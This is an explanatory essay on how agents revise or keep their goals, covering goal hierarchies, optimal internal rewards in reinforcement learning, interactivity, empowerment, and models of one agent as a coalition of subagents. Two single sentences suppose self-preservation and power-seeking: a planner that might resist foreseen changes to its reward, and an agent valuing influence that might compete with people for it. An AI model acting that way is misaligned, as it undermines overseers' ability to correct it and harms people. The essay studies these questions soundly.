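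The agent can also change the list itself by dropping a goal or by adopting a new one at any level, which moves the goals at that level and below down by one. Khan and Lespérance prove that a newly adopted goal becomes active if it is compatible with the active goals above it, even when it conflicts with goals further down. If the bankrupt student adopted "look after my father" as her first priority and this left no time for a PhD, the PhD would become inactive. She could then pursue happiness again, if that was compatible with caring for him.

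### Sampling possible executions

Compatible goals may be achievable together only if the agent carries out the steps in a certain order, for example by collecting the tent before it catches the ferry. Leask's GROVE model therefore compares whole courses of action. The agent takes the plans available for each goal, works out the sequences of steps they allow, and combines sequences for different goals into single orderings, called interleavings. It discards those it can't carry out, ranks the rest by preference, and commits to the top one.

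Leask illustrates the revisions this should produce with a rover collecting rocks on Mars. On its way to the first sample, the rover notices an interesting rock and has to check whether it can carry this one as well as the others. It adds the rock to its plans, but drops the intention when it gets closer and finds that the rock is the tip of a huge boulder. Later, its wheels slip and one sample falls into the collection bin. The rover should count that sample as delivered and stop trying to deliver it. Another sample falls on the ground, and the rover should try to pick it up because it is still undelivered. The rover should also abandon a half-finished task if, given the progress it has made, it would prefer an incompatible one.

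The full comparison is possible only for small problems. Two ten-step plans can be interleaved in 184,756 ways, and three in over five trillion. The bounded version of GROVE therefore samples the possible executions, and Leask states conditions under which it still commits to a rational execution.

If one workable interleaving in a hundred is good enough, an agent that draws 300 independently at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that is, whether there are thousands of interleavings or trillions. If only one in a million is good enough, 300 draws will almost certainly find none. Sampling therefore works well when acceptable interleavings are common and badly when they are rare.

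### How deep do these revisions go?

The Tileworld agents constantly change their target, but a hole is worth the same number of points throughout, so they change only how they collect points. The Mars rover is similar. Leask describes its interest in the new rock as a new desire, but the rover already had the task of collecting samples, and the rock is one more sample.

A fixed utility function reproduces the choices of the student with three goals, even though she looks like a better candidate for goal revision because she stops pursuing wealth and happiness and starts a PhD. Suppose being rich is worth 4 to her, a PhD 2 and happiness 1. Before the bankruptcy, wealth and happiness together are worth 5, and the PhD is worth 2. Afterwards, she can have either the PhD for 2 or happiness for 1, so she chooses the PhD. Any finite list of this kind has such a function, with each goal worth twice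 as much as the next one down. We can write her function down before the bankruptcy, unlike the one that gives 1 to whatever the agent does, and it correctly predicts what she will do afterwards.

Adopting or dropping a goal changes the function. When the birdwatcher came to care about the marsh, we could say that she dropped the list and adopted the marsh's survival as her first priority. Khan and Lespérance's theory then correctly determines which of her other goals can stay active. But it allows her to adopt any goal she doesn't have and drop any goal she has, without giving conditions under which she should do either. Cohen and Levesque's rule also covers only the consequences of dropping a goal. The birdwatcher can cancel her puffin trip because the list was the reason for it, but if she pursued the list for its own sake, the rule can't explain why she dropped it.

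A theory by Célia da Costa Pereira and colleagues, which Khan and Lespérance discuss, goes a little further. Its agent has rules that produce desires from its beliefs and other desires, such as "if it is going to rain, want an umbrella". When its beliefs change, the agent drops desires that its rules no longer support and adds newly supported ones. But the rules change only when the agent adopts a desire outright, in which case it adds a rule that produces this desire whatever it believes.

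So these are mainly theories of commitment, which explain how an agent with a given ranking of goals should organise its pursuit of them. They still help to explain why final goals last. A resolute chooser considers a tempting alternative and refuses it, but a committed agent usually doesn't consider alternatives at all. Someone may remain a surgeon for twenty years without judging that surgery is better than teaching, because nothing prompted her to compare them. Once something does, her goal may change quickly, because its stability did not come from a strong preference.

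It is harder for the birdwatcher to calculate when to reconsider her list than when to reconsider a trip. The value of deliberation depends on how much better her next action would be, so she needs a way to score that action. When she reconsiders a trip, her list provides the scores. If she also uses the list to score the result of reconsidering the list itself, losing interest in it will usually count as a loss, and the calculation will favor leaving it alone. If she uses the values she would have afterwards, she has to know what they are before she has done the thinking.

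## Can a limited agent do better by pursuing a goal other than the one it is judged by?

The birdwatcher has to decide which values to score by before she can score a replacement for her list. The designer of an artificial agent already has a standard, and can give copies of the agent different goals, run each one, and measure the results by that standard. When the agent has limited abilities, the copy that does best by the designer's standard often pursues a different goal.

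### The optimal reward problem

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a number called a reward after each action and learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The same reward usually guides the agent's learning and measures its success. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separate these two roles. They judge the agent by one function, F, and let it learn from another, r. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, write the best reward function for an agent A as

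r\* = arg max over r in R of E[F(h)], where M ∼ P and h ∼ ⟨A(r), M⟩

- M is an environment, drawn at random from a distribution P.
- h is the history of one whole lifetime, which results when agent A learns from reward r in M.
- F(h) is the designer's score for that lifetime.
- E averages the score over environments and over chance events within them.
- R is the set of reward functions that this agent can use, and "arg max" picks the one with the highest average score.

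Suppose an animal that learns from a certain reward eats 6,000 meals when water is near its food and 4,000 when the water is far away. If both environments are equally likely and F counts meals, this reward scores an average of 5,000.

R includes the reward that equals F, so r\* scores at least as high as that one. The formula also includes the agent, so the best reward for one agent may be bad for another. Russell and Subramanian looked for the program that was best by an outside standard among those a machine could run, and here the program's goal can also be adjusted.

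### Hunger and thirst

Singh, Lewis and Barto tested this with a simulated animal in a 6-by-6 grid. Walls with gaps in them divide the grid into four rooms. One corner always has food and another has water, but the corners differ between lifetimes. Eating makes the animal full for one step and raises its fitness by 1. Drinking adds nothing to its fitness, but the animal can't eat while thirsty, and after a drink it has a 10 per cent chance at each step of becoming thirsty again.

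They tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave a number between −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger and thirst. The animal lived for 75,000 steps and used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the future reward from each action in each situation. The reward function that led to the most eating was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

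The animal is hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most. In that row, thirst reduces the reward by a further 0.04 per step. Every reward function that beat the best food-only one penalized thirst. The size of the penalty also mattered, because some reward functions made the animal so keen to avoid thirst that it ate too little.

An animal rewarded only for food could in principle learn that it has to drink first. A penalty for thirst gives it a reason to drink before it has learned this. The animal needs water in every environment, so the designer can build that need into the reward, though the animal still has to learn where the water is.

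Part of the result comes from the learning method. Animals that were rewarded for eating and got exactly zero otherwise did very badly. Singh and colleagues think this is because slightly negative rewards make untried actions look better by comparison, which encourages the animal to explore. So two reward functions that differ only by a constant represent the same goal for a perfect agent but can produce very different results in a limited one.

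In another experiment, the food was in boxes, but the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 of the animal's 20,000 steps. The best of 54,000 reward functions made hunger slightly less unpleasant when a box was half open. The animal therefore kept opening empty boxes, and had already learned to open them when the food arrived. With the best reward based on food alone, it only began learning about boxes after the food arrived.

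### Matching the reward to the limitation

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, varied the agent's limitations directly. Their agent is a bird in a 3-by-3 grid made of three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the end of a different one. The designer judges the bird by how many worms it eats. The bird learns a model of the grid and uses it to plan a fixed number of steps ahead. From some places it must look eight steps ahead to foresee eating the worm, so a bird that plans only three steps ahead may find all its moves equally good, and then it moves at random.

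Sorg and colleagues added a reward for variety, equal to 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. This reward is 0.5 after two steps and 0.9 after ten. For each planning depth, they searched for the best mixture of this reward and the reward for eating, then tested that mixture in 200 trials of 200,000 steps each.

At depth 0 the mixture made no difference, because a bird that doesn't plan ignores its reward. At depth 8 or more, the reward for eating already produced optimal behaviour. At the depths in between, the mixture helped a great deal, sometimes at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

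They then let the bird plan as far ahead as it liked, but hid the worm until the bird was standing on it.

| Bird | Worms per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Reward for eating only | 0.009 |
| Random moves | 6.0 |
| Reward for eating and variety | 74.5 |
| Keeps track of where it has looked | 115.3 |

With a reward for eating only, the bird averaged fewer than two worms in 200,000 steps. Its model treats the current observation as the whole situation, so the bird keeps expecting food where it has eaten before and gets stuck. The best mixture gave variety a weight of 0.989 and eating a weight of 0.147. Repeating an action after ten steps therefore earned 0.89, about six times what eating a worm added. With this mixture, the bird ate more than 8,000 times as many worms as it did when rewarded only for eating.

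The reward that helps an agent depends on the agent's limitation. In another grid, the bird can't tell apart the two squares of a dark room. With the ordinary reward, it keeps entering and leaving on the same side, because it expects to come out on the other side sometimes. Sorg and colleagues added a penalty for being in places where the bird's model predicts badly, and a reward for trying actions it has rarely taken. The bird then went the long way round, and its intake rose from 13.8 to 89.5 worms per 1,000 steps, close to the 90.3 for the best route that avoids the room. In a grid with a powerful fan, a rounded version of the same reward raised intake from 33.5 to 80.1.

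They designed these grids to expose particular limitations and chose rewards that seemed likely to help, so we can infer little about other tasks from the size of the gains. But they also tried Acrobot, a standard task in which an agent swings a jointed arm until its tip passes a line. Rewarding the agent for the height of the tip helped at every level of detail they tested except the coarsest.

### Why the advantage disappears

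An internal reward can affect the designer's score only by changing what the agent does. If an agent can find and carry out the behaviour with the highest expected score, it will do so when rewarded by the designer's measure, and no other reward can improve on that. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that unbounded agents gain nothing from a separate goal, and that the possible gain shrinks as an agent's limits are relaxed. The bird's planning depth is an example, although the benefit doesn't shrink steadily as depth increases, because a bird that can't plan at all also gains nothing.

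An ideal test would compare the best limited agent that uses the designer's reward with the best one that uses any reward. Finding either is too difficult, so most of the experiments keep the agent's other settings fixed. Improving those settings might therefore produce some of the gain without changing the reward. In Acrobot, though, changing the reward often helped more than changing the level of detail.

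Time is also a limit. Even without a penalty for thirst, the thirsty animal could learn to drink if it lived long enough in an unchanging environment, but the meals it missed while learning would still lower its total.

An internal reward can be more than a hint about how to reach the designer's goal. Shaping rewards, which Andrew Ng and colleagues described in 1999, are only hints. They can speed up learning without changing which policy is optimal. Eric Wiewiora later showed that they are equivalent to giving the learner different starting estimates, which experience eventually overwrites. Shaping rewards can help a slow learner, but the bird that can't see worms will never carry out the optimal policy, however long it learns. It needs a reward that would mislead a more capable bird, which would seek variety even when this meant fewer worms.

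### Worlds too big to learn

In the corridors, the bird's planning limit disappears at eight steps. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's big world hypothesis (2024) is that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment, so it can never learn the whole solution. Such an agent has to keep deciding what to remember and what to forget, as *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) describes the same trade-off between taking in information and discarding it.

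Suppose a birdwatcher alternates between two marshes, spending ten days at each visit. The birds come at high tide at one marsh and at low tide at the other. She can remember only one rule about when they come, and not which marsh it applies to. If she never changes the rule, she will be right half the time. If she changes it whenever it fails, she will be wrong on the first day of each visit and right on the other nine. She therefore does better by continuing to revise the rule, even though the birds' schedule at each marsh stays the same.

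More memory doesn't always solve the problem. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) compares how fast an agent's mental resources grow with how fast the world becomes more complex. If the resources grow faster, the agent's losses tend to zero. Otherwise, the agent effectively ignores almost all possible states of the world in the long run, and it can even do worse with more memory because it has less memory for each state.

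Whether the real world is big in this sense is an open question. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the hypothesis that it is with the Platonic representation hypothesis, proposed by Huh and colleagues. If the Platonic hypothesis is right, learned simulators may converge on the process that generates reality, and an agent trained in one could cope with the real world without further learning.

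### An objective that requires constant learning

In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) guarantee that the environment is always larger than the agent by putting the agent inside it. The environment is a computation that can run any program, and each part of it changes according to the parts nearby. One example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells. The agent is an automaton in a finite region of this environment that reads inputs, updates its internal state and produces outputs. However large the agent is, there are always patterns of behaviour that it can't produce.

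They propose that such an agent should maximise what they call interactivity:

interactivity = K(future) − K(future | past)

Here K(future) is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's future inputs and outputs, and K(future | past) is the length of the shortest program that does so given the past ones. Interactivity is about zero for an agent that always does the same thing, because both programs are short, and for one that acts on coin flips, because both are long and about the same length. An agent that stores 1,000 random bits and outputs them over and over has an interactivity of about 1,000, because describing its future from scratch takes about 1,000 bits and its past contains nearly all of that information. It would need more memory to score much higher. Lewandowski and colleagues prove more generally that an agent's capacity limits its maximum interactivity.

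The agent that repeats its 1,000 bits has nothing more to learn, so high interactivity in this sense doesn't require learning forever. Their proof that it is suboptimal to stop learning concerns a second version of the measure. Since no program can calculate K in general, this version uses the agent's own prediction errors:

Σ [(error if the predictor stops learning now)² − (error if it keeps learning)²]

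Suppose a frozen predictor would make errors of 0.5 and 0.6 over the next two steps, and one that keeps learning would make errors of 0.3 and 0.2. The score is the frozen predictor's total squared error minus the learning predictor's, or (0.25 + 0.36) − (0.09 + 0.04) = 0.48. If the predictor stops learning, the two sets of errors are the same and the score is zero. If the policy stops changing, the predictor can learn everything about it, and the score then also falls to zero. An agent that can score above zero therefore makes a mistake if it stops learning or stops changing its policy. This follows almost directly from the definition of the score, so it doesn't show that other objectives also require constant learning.

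Lewandowski and colleagues tested the idea on an agent that observes only its own actions. It has to act in ways that its predictor can't yet predict but can learn to predict. The predictor was linear, and the policy was a deep network, either linear or with nonlinear ReLU units. The nonlinear network can represent many more policies, but its interactivity collapsed and its actions had no predictable structure. The linear network sustained its interactivity by producing a wave that kept changing. Adding layers increased its interactivity a lot, but widening them increased it only slightly. The researchers link the nonlinear network's failure to loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually loses its ability to learn.

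This supports changing one's policy, not one's final goals, since the agent pursues interactivity throughout. The changing wave also achieves nothing outside the agent. To reach a goal such as protecting a marsh, the agent would also need a model of the outside world and some standard for choosing which behaviour to learn. Lewandowski and colleagues speculate that an agent that can sustain a certain level of interactivity can learn any behaviour at or below that level, including behaviour that maximises reward. Even if they are right, that ability wouldn't give the agent a reason to protect the marsh. They also suggest using interactivity as an extra reward for exploration. A designer could test it like the bird's reward for variety, by checking whether it raises the designer's score.

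### Goals from influence over the future

Ringstrom and Schrater (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, propose removing the reward function altogether. Their agent instead calculates κ, its chance of achieving a goal without violating a constraint. From a state x, this is

κ(x) = max over actions of [g × c + (1 − g) × c × expected κ(next state)]

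where g is the chance that the action achieves the goal now, and c is the chance that it violates no constraint. Suppose a honey badger can keep trying to take honey from a nest. Each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success and, independently, a 90 per cent chance of being safe. Then κ = 0.27 + 0.63κ, so the badger has a 73 per cent chance of getting the honey safely.

Ringstrom and Schrater object that rewards hide this kind of information. If success is worth 1 and death is worth −1, an expected reward of 0 could mean a 50% chance of each or no chance of either. Their agent keeps the probabilities separate and can reuse its solution for one goal in a plan for another.

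The agent finds possible goals in its world model. Any action that changes another system can become a goal. For example, a badger could make a goal of drinking at a lake, because drinking changes how thirsty it is. One proposed way to decide which goals are worth pursuing is empowerment, a measure of the agent's influence over its future. A key to a mountain pass would be valuable because it lets the badger reach more places, even if nobody has assigned a reward to keys.

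Empowerment explains how an agent could acquire new goals when it discovers new possibilities. But an agent that always prefers more influence still has a fixed standard, and its new goals are means to influence. Empowerment also leaves out some things people want. The birdwatcher may want the marsh to survive after her death, when she can no longer influence anything. And an artificial agent that valued influence for its own sake might compete with people for it.

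### Has anything final been revised?

A defender of fixed utility functions can point out that F stays the same in all of Singh and colleagues' experiments. The designer wants the animal to eat, and I think the defender is right that the designer penalizes thirst as a means to that end. For the animal, avoiding thirst is a goal in itself, because the penalty is part of its basic reward. But that reward also stays the same throughout the animal's life. So the experiments show that an animal's fixed goal can usefully differ from its designer's, without showing that an agent benefits from revising its goal.

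Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, come closer to goal revision. Their method uses the agent's experience to adjust its internal reward during its lifetime, in order to improve its performance by the designer's measure. Whether this counts as goal revision depends on what we call the agent. If the agent includes the adjustment process, it has one unchanging goal and keeps finding better ways to pursue it. If the agent is only the planner, its final goal changes repeatedly, and it might try to prevent the changes if it foresaw them.

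Suppose the designer decides to count berries instead of worms. The adjustment process will start to favour rewards that lead to more berries, but a planner that keeps its old reward will go on looking for worms. The whole system therefore adapts to a change in the outer measure, which the planner doesn't do on its own.

Animals have no designer, but Singh and colleagues suggest that evolution plays a similar role, with reproductive success as F. They cite Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), who argue that an agent with a perfect understanding of the world would do best by caring only about its number of descendants. Without that understanding, it does better if it also values things like food and sex. This could explain why monkeys will work on mechanical puzzles for hours without any other reward. *Where does value come from?*, by Juechems and Summerfield, reviews theories of reward in which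 animals keep track of their current and desired internal states, but these theories still have to explain why an animal desires those states.

Unlike a designer, evolution has no preferences. A designer who wants a bird to eat worms has a reason to change the bird's reward if it stops eating them. If a person's love of puzzles no longer helps her have children, that gives her no reason to give up puzzles unless she wants children. Reproductive success helps explain why she has her goals, but she doesn't have to judge them by it.

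A person can also act as her own designer by choosing a goal for herself. Suppose a woman wants to stay healthy and takes up tennis because she knows she will exercise more if she cares about winning. A perfect planner would not need to care about winning to exercise enough. If she later comes to value winning for its own sake and plays on with an injured knee, her doctor can tell her that tennis is now harming her health, but this shows that she has made a mistake only if she still wants to be judged by her health.

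## Can one agent be modelled as a coalition of goals?

The tennis player with the injured knee seems to have two goals, staying healthy and winning, and over the years winning has come to influence her choices more. On this description, the relative influence of her goals changed, but she never replaced one utility function with another. The same could be true of the birdwatcher, if she already cared a little about the marsh before her summer there.

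We can model each goal as a subagent, a part of the agent with its own utility function and some influence over what the agent does. Their utility functions can then stay fixed while the whole agent changes what it pursues. But the model needs a rule for combining the subagents' utility functions, and a theorem shows that few such rules are possible.

### Harsanyi's weighted sum

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi considered a group that meets three conditions:

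- Every member maximises expected utility.
- The group as a whole does too.
- If all the members are indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

He proved that the group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant. If the group also agrees with its members whenever they all prefer the same thing, no weight has to be negative.

With two members, Alice and Bob, the proof is short. Every lottery gives them a pair of expected utilities. By the third condition, two lotteries with the same pair have the same value for the group, so the group's value depends only on the pair. If a coin, fair or biased, chooses between two lotteries, Alice's expected utility is the average of what the two lotteries give her, weighted by the coin's probabilities, and the same is true for Bob. The group maximises expected utility, so its value is averaged in the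 same way. The group's value is therefore a function of the pair that preserves weighted averages, and any such function is a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's expected utilities plus a constant.

### Dividing a cake

Richard Ngo, a researcher who left OpenAI to work independently on the theory of agency, complained in 2025 that such sums are too inflexible. In his example, Alice's and Bob's utilities are each proportional to how much cake they get. If Alice gets a share x and has a weight of w, the group maximises

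wx + (1 − w)(1 − x) = (1 − w) + (2w − 1)x

When w is above 0.5, this rises with x, so Alice gets the whole cake. When w is below 0.5, Bob gets it. At exactly 0.5, the group is indifferent between all divisions, so even a tiny incentive could decide which one it chooses.

Suppose the group maximises a product instead:

x^w × (1 − x)^(1−w)

Taking logarithms and setting the slope to zero gives w/x = (1 − w)/(1 − x), so Alice's share x equals her influence w. The method is a weighted version of John Nash's solution to bargaining problems, and the mathematician Scott Garrabrant defends similar products in a series of posts on "geometric rationality".

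If the "cake" is the birdwatcher's free weekends, the two rules describe very different people.

| Influence of the marsh | Weekends on the marsh, sum | Weekends on the marsh, product |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0% | 30% |
| 0.49 | 0% | 49% |
| 0.51 | 100% | 51% |
| 0.70 | 100% | 70% |

Under the sum, a tiny shift in influence between the goals makes her drop her list overnight, whereas under the product she moves gradually from one goal to the other.

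The jump depends on assuming that the tenth weekend is worth as much as the first. If each member's utility is the square root of its share, maximising the sum gives the marsh 52 per cent of her weekends at an influence of 0.51 and 69 per cent at 0.6. If utility is the logarithm of the share, maximising the sum and maximising the product always give the same split. So Harsanyi's rule can also describe gradual change, as long as returns diminish.

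A reader of Ngo's proposal added that even Alice and Bob, with their linear utilities, might welcome an all-or-nothing rule. Suppose the group's budget buys ten cakes for whoever is cheaper to supply or six for the other, and each is equally likely to be cheaper. Splitting the budget gives each of them five cakes or three, an average of four. Spending it all on the cheaper one gives each of them ten cakes half the time, an average of five. Ngo accepts this but thinks the deal is fragile, because each has a reason to misreport the costs, and whoever learns that they will get no more cake has a reason to leave. One of Alice's friends could also offer the group cheap pies on condition that Alice eats them, which would draw Bob's resources towards her.

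The two rules also differ over indivisible goods. Suppose there is only one trip, worth 1 to whoever gets it and 0 to the other, and Alice and Bob have equal influence. Giving it to either of them makes the product zero. Tossing a coin gives each an expected utility of 0.5, so the product is positive and the group strictly prefers the toss. An expected utility maximiser cannot strictly prefer the toss to both outcomes, because it values a toss at the average of its two results. The group's preference therefore violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. Garrabrant rejects the axiom on the grounds that rational agents should be able to lock in values such as fairness by an earlier agreement. The group would need such an agreement because, once the coin has landed, under the same rule it would prefer to toss again.

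### What moves the influence

Andrew Critch's work on negotiable reinforcement learning gives one reason why w should change. When two members of a group disagree about the future, each expects to gain from a bet that gives the better forecaster more influence over later choices, so both will accept it at the outset. After each event, the group multiplies each member's weight by the probability that member had assigned to the event, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

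Suppose the part of the birdwatcher that cares about the marsh starts with an influence of 0.3, and the part that cares about the list starts with 0.7. The first part thinks a spring flood is 80 per cent likely, and the second thinks it is 40 per cent likely. If the flood comes, the weights become 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, so the marsh's influence rises to 46 per cent of the total. After a second flood with the same predictions, it rises to 63 per cent. Under the product, she would spend 30, then 46, then 63 per cent of her weekends at the marsh. Under the sum with linear utilities, she would ignore the marsh until the second flood and then spend every weekend there.

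But predicting floods well is an odd reason to care more about a marsh. Both parts also accepted the betting rule at the start, so a defender of fixed goals can say the whole agent is following a policy it chose before the first flood.

Ngo had sketched a looser mechanism in an earlier post, *Coalitional agency*. His example is a medieval believer who wants above all for his soul to reach heaven, and then concludes that there are no souls and no heaven. If his goal could never change, he would have to act on ever more convoluted scenarios in which God exists after all. Dropping the goal would be more sensible, as would adapting it, perhaps into avoiding torture while he is alive. Ngo suggests that an agent has a general goal of making its other goals simpler and more systematic, and that this goal bargains with the rest. The outcome depends heavily on history, so a crude goal that gained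 influence early can keep it long after more sophisticated ones have appeared. Ngo thinks his own childhood goals have done this.

Ngo lists several weak points in his own proposal. Bargaining requires subagents that understand their situation, which is plausible for a whole worldview but not for a small habit. The agent may have no control over how learning changes it. Nobody enforces a bargain between a person's earlier and later selves. He hopes that an agent will honour old agreements because it wants its future self to honour the ones it makes now, but he has not shown that it would.

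### Ngo's coalitional agency

Ngo's later proposal combines two theories. He takes from expected utility theory the mathematics of games and bargaining, which describes how agents with different goals compete and cooperate. He objects that the rest of the theory treats beliefs and goals as separate, although an agent builds both from the same concepts and both change when the concepts do. He also thinks it fits badly with habits that an agent learns by trial and error before it has any idea why they work.

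The other theory is active inference, which comes from neuroscience. It models the brain as a stack of levels. Each level predicts the activity of the level below, the lowest level predicts the input from the senses, and prediction errors travel back up. When a prediction fails, the brain can revise it or act to make it come true. A man who is cold but strongly predicts that he will be warm can put on a jumper. In this theory, a goal is a belief so rigid that acting to make it true is easier than giving it up. The theory represents goals as probabilities over outcomes, and we can read the logarithm of each probability as a utility. If a goal gives the marsh's survival a probability of 0.9 and its loss 0.1, the utility of survival is higher by ln 9, or about 2.2.

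As Ngo understands active inference, the parts of an agent cooperate, and conflict arises only between agents. He wants a "scale-free" theory, one that applies equally to a part of a mind, a person, a company and a country. So he asks which procedures would keep the parts honest. Such procedures are incentive-compatible, meaning that every participant does best by following them sincerely.

His best-known example is "I cut, you choose", which protects both sides but doesn't quite meet that definition. Suppose the birdwatcher has ten free weekends in spring and ten in autumn. The part of her that cares about the list values all twenty equally, and the part that cares about the marsh values only the spring ones. If the list part cuts sincerely, it makes two piles that it values equally and gets ten weekends. But if it knows what the marsh part wants, it can put six spring weekends in one pile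 and everything else in the other. The marsh part then takes the six, and the list part gets fourteen.

Ngo proposes a different mechanism for each of three tasks.

He suggests that the subagents predict what will happen by trading in a prediction market, like the one in Garrabrant's logical induction. Each can specialise in what it knows best.

He suggests auctions for choosing actions, because making a complex plan succeed requires controlling all its parts together, whereas someone who expects it to succeed can profit by predicting any one part. In a framework called BRIA, subagents bid for the right to carry out a plan, and the winner receives whatever reward it brings. A subagent that bids 10 for a plan that brings 8 loses 2, which discourages exaggeration.

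Ngo suggests voting to decide what counts as a reward, since no later event shows which values were correct. He borrows a rule from Toby Newberry and Toby Ord's idea of a moral parliament, in which each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes. This rule encourages compromise. Suppose the voter for the list has 60 per cent of the votes and the voter for the marsh has 40, and each values its own favourite at 1 and the other's at 0. If each votes for its favourite, their expected values are 0.6 and 0.4. If a third option is worth 0.8 to each of them, both will switch their votes to it. Ngo admits that they also have a reason to start from extreme positions, so that the other side has to concede more in return for moderation.

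Harsanyi's theorem, the bargaining solutions, logical induction and BRIA are formal mathematics, but the account that joins them is a sketch. Ngo's "coalitional agency hypothesis" is that utility maximisers who bargained over how to make decisions would often end up with something like his market, auction and vote. We could then call the market's prices the coalition's beliefs and the result of the vote its goals. He counts Critch's betting result as support, but nobody has proved the hypothesis, and he calls the work "vague and tentative".

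*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proves theorems about one part of this picture. It treats each member as a probability distribution over outcomes and defines a member's welfare from an outcome as the logarithm of the probability that member assigns to it. A logarithmic pool combines the members by raising each member's probabilities to a weight, multiplying them together, and rescaling the result so that it sums to one. The pool can make every member better off when there are three or more possible outcomes, but never when there are only two.

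Suppose the birdwatcher can spend a weekend clearing ditches on the marsh, chasing a rare bird at sea, or counting rare birds on the marsh. Each of two equally weighted members assigns a probability of 70 per cent to the count, 29.9 per cent to its own favourite and 0.1 per cent to the other's. The pool assigns about 95 per cent to the count, because each member gives the other's favourite almost no probability. Each member's expected welfare rises from −0.62 under its own distribution to −0.53 under the pool. This gain depends on the count being available as an option that both members favour.

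Part of this gain comes from the model's measure of welfare. A member that gives 70 per cent to the count would have the highest welfare if the count were certain, so even its own distribution isn't the one it would choose.

### Agents made of agents

Jan Kulveit's 2024 post *Hierarchical Agency*, a conversation with Anthropic's language model Claude, sets out what such a theory would have to do. It concerns systems where it helps to treat both the whole and its parts as agents, such as a corporation and its departments. Kulveit follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in treating something as an agent when attributing beliefs and desires to it helps us predict its behaviour. A corporation passes this test, but a crowd in a shopping mall probably doesn't.

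Kulveit wants a formalism with three properties. The whole and its parts should be the same type of mathematical object, so a theory in which agents vote and produce a "contract" isn't good enough. The formalism should describe real situations, such as a whole that gains agency while its parts lose it. Its objects should represent goals and beliefs. He likes active inference because it expresses everything as beliefs. He hopes for a formalism that is as useful as game theory and could eventually define what it means for a person to treat her own conflicting desires kindly instead of suppressing them.

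A logarithmic pool has the first property, since pooling probability distributions produces another probability distribution, but it cannot represent a member that lies about its distribution. Ngo's market, auction and vote can describe such conflicts. But a decision procedure is not by itself an agent, and these three would have the first property only if his hypothesis is true.

A review posted under Kulveit's dialogue shows how the parts can qualify as agents when the whole doesn't. In the review, a decision counts as having a goal only if some combination of beliefs and utilities makes it uniquely best. Suppose two players each show heads, show tails or toss a coin. A player who wants to match, but believes the other will do the opposite of whatever he openly chooses, does best by tossing, so each player can have a goal when both toss. The pair can't have one, because two tosses are worth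 the average of the four results they might produce, and the pair could do at least as well by choosing the best of those results directly. By this test, Alice and Bob have no shared goal when they toss for the trip.

### A committee with vetoes

In all these models, the combined agent has a ranking or probability for every outcome. A coalition might instead leave some options unranked. John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) describes an agent that prefers a pizza with both pepperoni and mushroom to a pizza with either alone, and either alone to plain cheese, but won't swap pepperoni for mushroom or the reverse. Its preferences violate completeness, the first of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

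Being unable to rank two options is different from being indifferent between them. One way to tell them apart is to improve one option slightly. An indifferent agent would then prefer the improved option, even if the improvement were only a penny. But someone who can't rank a career as an accountant against one as a musician will usually still be unable to rank them when the accountant's salary rises by a dollar.

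Wentworth's agent behaves like a committee that acts only when all its members agree. One member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and each vetoes any swap that would take away its topping. He argues that such a committee can represent any preferences that contain no cycles. With finitely many options, the committee needs only finitely many members, two in the pizza example.

Modelling an agent as a committee can also explain why its choices depend on its history. A financial market is very hard to exploit, but in general it has no utility function, because the same prices can occur with different distributions of wealth among the traders, and a market whose pessimists are richer will buy different things. The traders never vote to redistribute their wealth, so the market has no preference between distributions. Wentworth conjectures that people are similar. His argument leaves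 out uncertainty, and a reader objected that parts of a mind may decide by majority or by force instead of unanimously. Another reader replied that if we count only the parts strong enough to block a particular decision, the result looks like unanimity again.

### Would the members sign a contract?

In 2023 Wentworth changed his mind. Nate Soares had persuaded him that a committee with vetoes wastes opportunities, and he and Lorell set out the argument in *Why Not Subagents?* Two friends, John and David, share a pizza, and both have to approve any change. *Why Not Subagents?* gives their utilities:

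| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. Yet both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

Suppose that in every three dinners, they have a mushroom pizza once and can change it only to anchovy, and they have an anchovy pizza twice and can change it only to pepperoni. With both vetoes in place, they eat mushroom once and anchovy twice. Now they sign a contract under which John gives up his veto and David tosses a coin to decide whether to give up his. On average they still eat anchovy twice, but the other dinner is pepperoni instead of mushroom, and each of them gains 1.

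Wentworth and Lorell claim that such a contract exists whenever one option is better than another and some third option is unranked against both. If no such trio exists, a utility function already fits the committee's choices. So they conclude that members with vetoes will keep signing contracts until the committee becomes a utility maximiser. They admit that members must agree about which offers are likely, and that in the simple version members think ahead when they sign but not when they trade. Private information can also prevent a bargain that would benefit both sides, as the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed for ordinary trade.

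### Planning without a complete ranking

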